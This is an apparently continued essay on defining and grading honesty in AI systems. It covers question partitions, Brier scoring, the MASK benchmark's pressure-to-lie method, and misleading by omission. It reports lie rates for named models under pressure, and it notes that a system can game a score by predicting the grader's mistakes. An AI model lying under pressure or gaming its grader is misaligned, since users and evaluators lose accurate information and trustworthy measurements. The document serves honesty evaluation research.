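A benchmark with a correct answer key has the same weakness, because a system with full marks may be reporting its beliefs or predicting the key. To tell these apart, a grader needs evidence of what the system believes and cases where the system has some reason to say something else.

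### When the system and the asker use different cells

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment and that every question clearly refers to one of them. In partition theory terms, the asker and the system divide the worlds into the same cells. Christiano and colleagues call a failure of this assumption an ontology mismatch.

If someone asks when the invented field of "entermolecule chemistry" began, the system's model may contain no variable for the date. The best reply is probably "There is no such field", which needs its own cell, as with other false presuppositions. But the system can assign that cell a probability only if it has some idea of what the term would refer to. Friedl and colleagues ask what honesty would mean when a variable matches nothing in the agent's model, but leave the question open.

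### "Yale" and "not Yale"

Even with shared variables, the definition of honesty can count two contradictory answers as honest for the same beliefs, because the best guess depends on the question. The honest answer to "Where will Latif go?" is "Yale", but the honest answer to "Will Latif go to Yale?" is "no".

Teague argues in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* that such a pair of guesses is incoherent. The two questions have different partitions, but the set of worlds in which Latif goes to Yale is a cell in both. If a guess is just a proposition, someone who answers "Yale" to the first question has guessed that Latif will go to Yale, and answering "no" to the second contradicts that guess.

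The philosopher Ben Holguín, like Dorst and Mandelkern, replies that a guess is always relative to a question. The best guess is "Yale" when there are four options and "not Yale" when there are two. Someone who has just guessed "Yale" may be reluctant to say "no" to the two-option question, but Dorst and Mandelkern attribute this to the person still having the four-option question in mind.

Teague objects that people often answer a large question by considering smaller ones. Someone wondering who committed a murder might first consider whether the butler did it, which helps only if the two answers have to be consistent. It also sounds wrong to say, "My guess is that he won't go to Yale, but I wonder whether he'll go to Harvard, Stanford, NYU or Yale." The speaker must have noticed the change of question, since both questions are in the sentence. Still, Teague finds the original guesses intuitively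 correct and doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle.

The problem gets worse if someone asks about every school in turn. The honest answer is "no" each time, and the probability that it is correct is 62% for Yale, 70% for Harvard, 80% for Stanford and 88% for NYU. Together, the four answers imply that Latif won't go to any of the schools, although he is certain to go to one of them.

The reply that guesses are relative to questions is good enough for grading, because a grader using the 2026 definition already judges each answer against a particular variable. The grader should not combine best guesses about different questions into one proposition, or treat a contradiction between them as proof of lying. A bare "Yale" can still mislead the asker, because it sounds like a claim that Latif will probably go there.

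### Splitting a cell

Merging the other three schools into one cell changed the honest answer from "Yale" to "not Yale", and splitting a cell can change it too. Suppose the asker also wants to know whether Latif will have a scholarship if he goes to Yale, and the system assigns equal probability to the two possibilities. The 38% Yale cell then splits into two cells of 19% each. Harvard, at 30%, is now the most probable cell, so "Harvard" is the honest answer.

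The honest answer is now a different school, even though the system's beliefs about the schools haven't changed and the new question refines the old one.

This can happen with ordinary questions about dates. Suppose a system gives each of the 366 days of 1968 a 0.2% chance of being the day a town was founded. It also gives a 20% chance to 1 January 1970, because many databases use that date when the real one is missing. If someone asks for the year, the honest answer is 1968, with a probability of about 73%, but if they ask for the day, the honest answer is 1 January 1970.

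Whoever writes the question therefore partly determines which answer counts as honest. A grader who uses this definition should fix the cells in advance and give them to the system. Otherwise, an honest system that divides the possibilities differently may seem to be lying.

### Reporting probabilities

Both problems disappear if the system reports its probabilities instead of a best guess.

| Question | Best guess | Probabilities |
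|---|---|---|
| "Where will he go?" | Yale | Yale 38%, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20%, NYU 12% |
| "Will he go to Yale?" | no | yes 38%, no 62% |
| "Where will he go, and with a scholarship if it's Yale?" | Harvard | Yale with one 19%, Yale without one 19%, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20%, NYU 12% |

The probabilities are consistent even though the best guesses conflict. The two Yale cells in the last row add up to the 38% in the first row, and the other three schools add up to the 62% for "no". Partial answers also have probabilities, such as 68% for "Yale or Harvard".

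Graders can reward honest probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, an answerer who reports its actual probabilities gets the best expected score. If every other report has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. A well-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = Σ (r − x)²

The sum runs over all the cells. For each cell, r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the cell is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the system reports its actual probabilities and Latif goes to Yale, it scores

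(0.38 − 1)² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.12² = 0.53

The table compares this report with two others. The last column is the average score that the system expects, given its beliefs.

| Report | If Yale | If Harvard | If Stanford | If NYU | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38%, 30%, 20%, 12% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 25% for each school | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% for Yale | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.24 |

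Exaggeration and excessive caution both have worse expected scores than the honest report. This is true of any dishonest report, because if p is the probability that the system really gives to a cell, its expected score equals

(1 − Σ p²) + Σ (r − p)²

The system's report doesn't affect the first part. The second part is zero only if every reported probability matches the real one.

Some rules that look sensible lack this property. Suppose the system's score is the probability it gave to the true cell. The honest report then has an expected score of 0.29, while "100% for Yale" has an expected score of 0.38, so the rule rewards false certainty.

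Splitting a cell changes the expected Brier score but not which report has the best one. With Yale split in two, the honest report's expected score is 0.78 instead of 0.71. Graders should therefore compare Brier scores only between systems that answered the same questions with the same cells.

A good Brier score doesn't prove that a system is honest either, because the score also rewards knowledge. If a system has no idea whether Ann signed and honestly reports 50%, it scores 0.5. If another system is certain she signed but reports only 80%, it scores 0.08 if she did, which is much better.

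The theorem about feedback also applies to scoring rules. Someone has to decide which cell is true, and if that person makes predictable mistakes, the system can improve its score by predicting them. Friedl and colleagues add that a scoring rule rewards honesty in each case, whereas developers want a system that remains honest when nobody is scoring it.

Probabilities make more work for the asker, who has to read four numbers instead of one name. A question about which of ten people signed has 1,024 cells, each of which needs a probability. Giving one probability for each person would take only ten numbers, but they couldn't express a belief such as "either Ann or Cal signed, but not both". Friedl and colleagues prefer to study plain assertions, partly because language models normally answer that way.

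One compromise is to give a best guess with its probability, such as "Yale, but there's only a 38% chance". This prevents the asker from concluding that Latif will probably go to Yale. It doesn't fully solve the problem of split cells, since "Harvard, 30%" hides that Yale is more likely.

### Measuring belief separately from accuracy

To test honesty, a grader must find out what a system believes without relying on the answer being tested. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three stages:

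1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. For example, its instructions may include a fact but encourage it to tell the user a different story.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. If it is a yes/no matter, two further prompts ask related questions to check that the answers fit together.
3. Another language model works out what each response claims about the proposition, and a program compares the results.

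The third stage in effect assigns the statement and the belief to cells. The model has lied if they are in different cells and was honest if they are in the same one, even if both are false. Accuracy is a separate comparison between the belief and the facts. If the model avoids committing itself under pressure, or has no consistent belief, Ren and colleagues count the case as neither honest nor a lie.

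The table shows results for four of the models they tested, all now old.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar accuracy, but GPT-4o lied much more often. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (correlation −0.60).

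That score is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie, so evasive and confused answers raise it too. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest honesty score in the full results, at 86.9%, but the lowest share of honest answers. The post *smarter models lie less* criticises the score for this reason. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no consistent belief, the link between computing power and lying weakened but didn't disappear.

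Two checks suggest the test detects lies. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

Newer models have done much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the best honesty score is 96.28% and the lowest is 42.40%. Evasion and missing beliefs still make up about 25–35% of responses, so a score of 96% doesn't mean the model stated its belief 96% of the time. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most continued the old trend, but two were much more honest than the trend predicts and were also among the most accurate.

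MASK defines belief more strictly than the 2026 definitions do. A system that answers "Yale" when asked where Latif will go, and "no" when asked whether he'll go to Yale, gives the most probable answer both times. Under a consistency check like MASK's, the system would count as having no belief. The check works well for facts that a model has learned, but it can't measure honesty about uncertain matters.

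Some of the responses counted as lies are also open to interpretation. According to Scale Labs, around half of the disinformation prompts directly ask the model to take a false position. A model that writes a false press statement on request may deceive the public, but it hasn't necessarily deceived the user. Ren and colleagues designed the scenarios to imply an intent to mislead, but didn't test each response for that intent.

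### Misleading without stating a falsehood

MASK deliberately tests only false statements, not omissions. But people can also deceive with statements they believe. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) repeats an example from Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

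Mary's reply leaves both "yes" and "no" open, so the definition based on the most probable value doesn't determine whether it is honest. MASK would class the reply as evasive. The reply meets the simpler definition that Owain Evans and colleagues used in 2021, which requires only that an AI system believe what it states.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think these definitions are too narrow. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them good reason to trust whoever did it to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In a conversation meant to share information, this requires following all of Grice's maxims, not just the one about truthfulness. Mary is dishonest because she tells John less than he needs to know.

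The next table applies the four definitions to a clerk who is asked for a full list of signers. In every row except the second, the clerk believes that Ann and Ben signed and Cal didn't.

| Reply | Believes what is stated | Names the most probable cell | MASK's rule | Gives reason for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only Ann and Ben" | honest | honest | honest | honest |
| "All three", after an understandable mistake | honest | honest | honest | honest |
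| "Ann signed", to hide Ben's part | honest | no verdict | evasive | dishonest |
| "I don't know" | dishonest | no verdict | evasive | dishonest |
| "All three" | dishonest | dishonest | lie | dishonest |

The wider account also allows degrees of honesty. Hiding Ben's part is dishonest, but less so than denying it. Burying the answer in irrelevant detail can be dishonest too, if the aim is to stop the asker from finding it.

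Evans and colleagues argued for holding AI systems to a standard of truth instead of honesty. They worried, among other things, that a system required to state only what it believes would have an incentive to adopt convenient false beliefs. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues answer with a story about a detective who wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society and takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat. He believes what he tells the members, but he is carrying out a plan to deceive them. If the whole plan counts as one act, that act is dishonest. This response works as a definition, but a grader who sees only the answers would see no sign of the plan.

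The account adds a maxim called Consideration to Grice's list. Speakers shouldn't assert something if they have reason to think that a listener who knew how good the evidence was wouldn't rely on it, given what is at stake. For example, if Norma has read a weather report and reasonably believes it won't rain, she can tell this to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. But if the listener is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should mention her doubts.

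This maxim helps with the bare answer "Yale", which is honest between friends making guesses. If the asker is about to sign a lease near Yale on Latif's behalf, the system should add that he is more likely to go elsewhere. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the second asker needs to know them.

A drawback of this account is that a grader can no longer determine honesty from the answer and the system's beliefs alone. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also hold that honesty applies only to systems that people can appropriately treat as persons, because trust is more than relying on a tool. They take no position on whether any AI system qualifies. For a system that is only a tool, they would ask whether its output is reliable.

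Whether an omission is dishonest also depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would harm a client isn't being dishonest as a lawyer, as long as the court isn't misled, but a friend who kept quiet about the same facts might be. People use chatbots as friends, research assistants, doctors and legal advisers, sometimes within one conversation, so it is often unclear which standard applies. A benchmark that penalises omissions should therefore state the system's role and the purpose of the conversation in the prompt.
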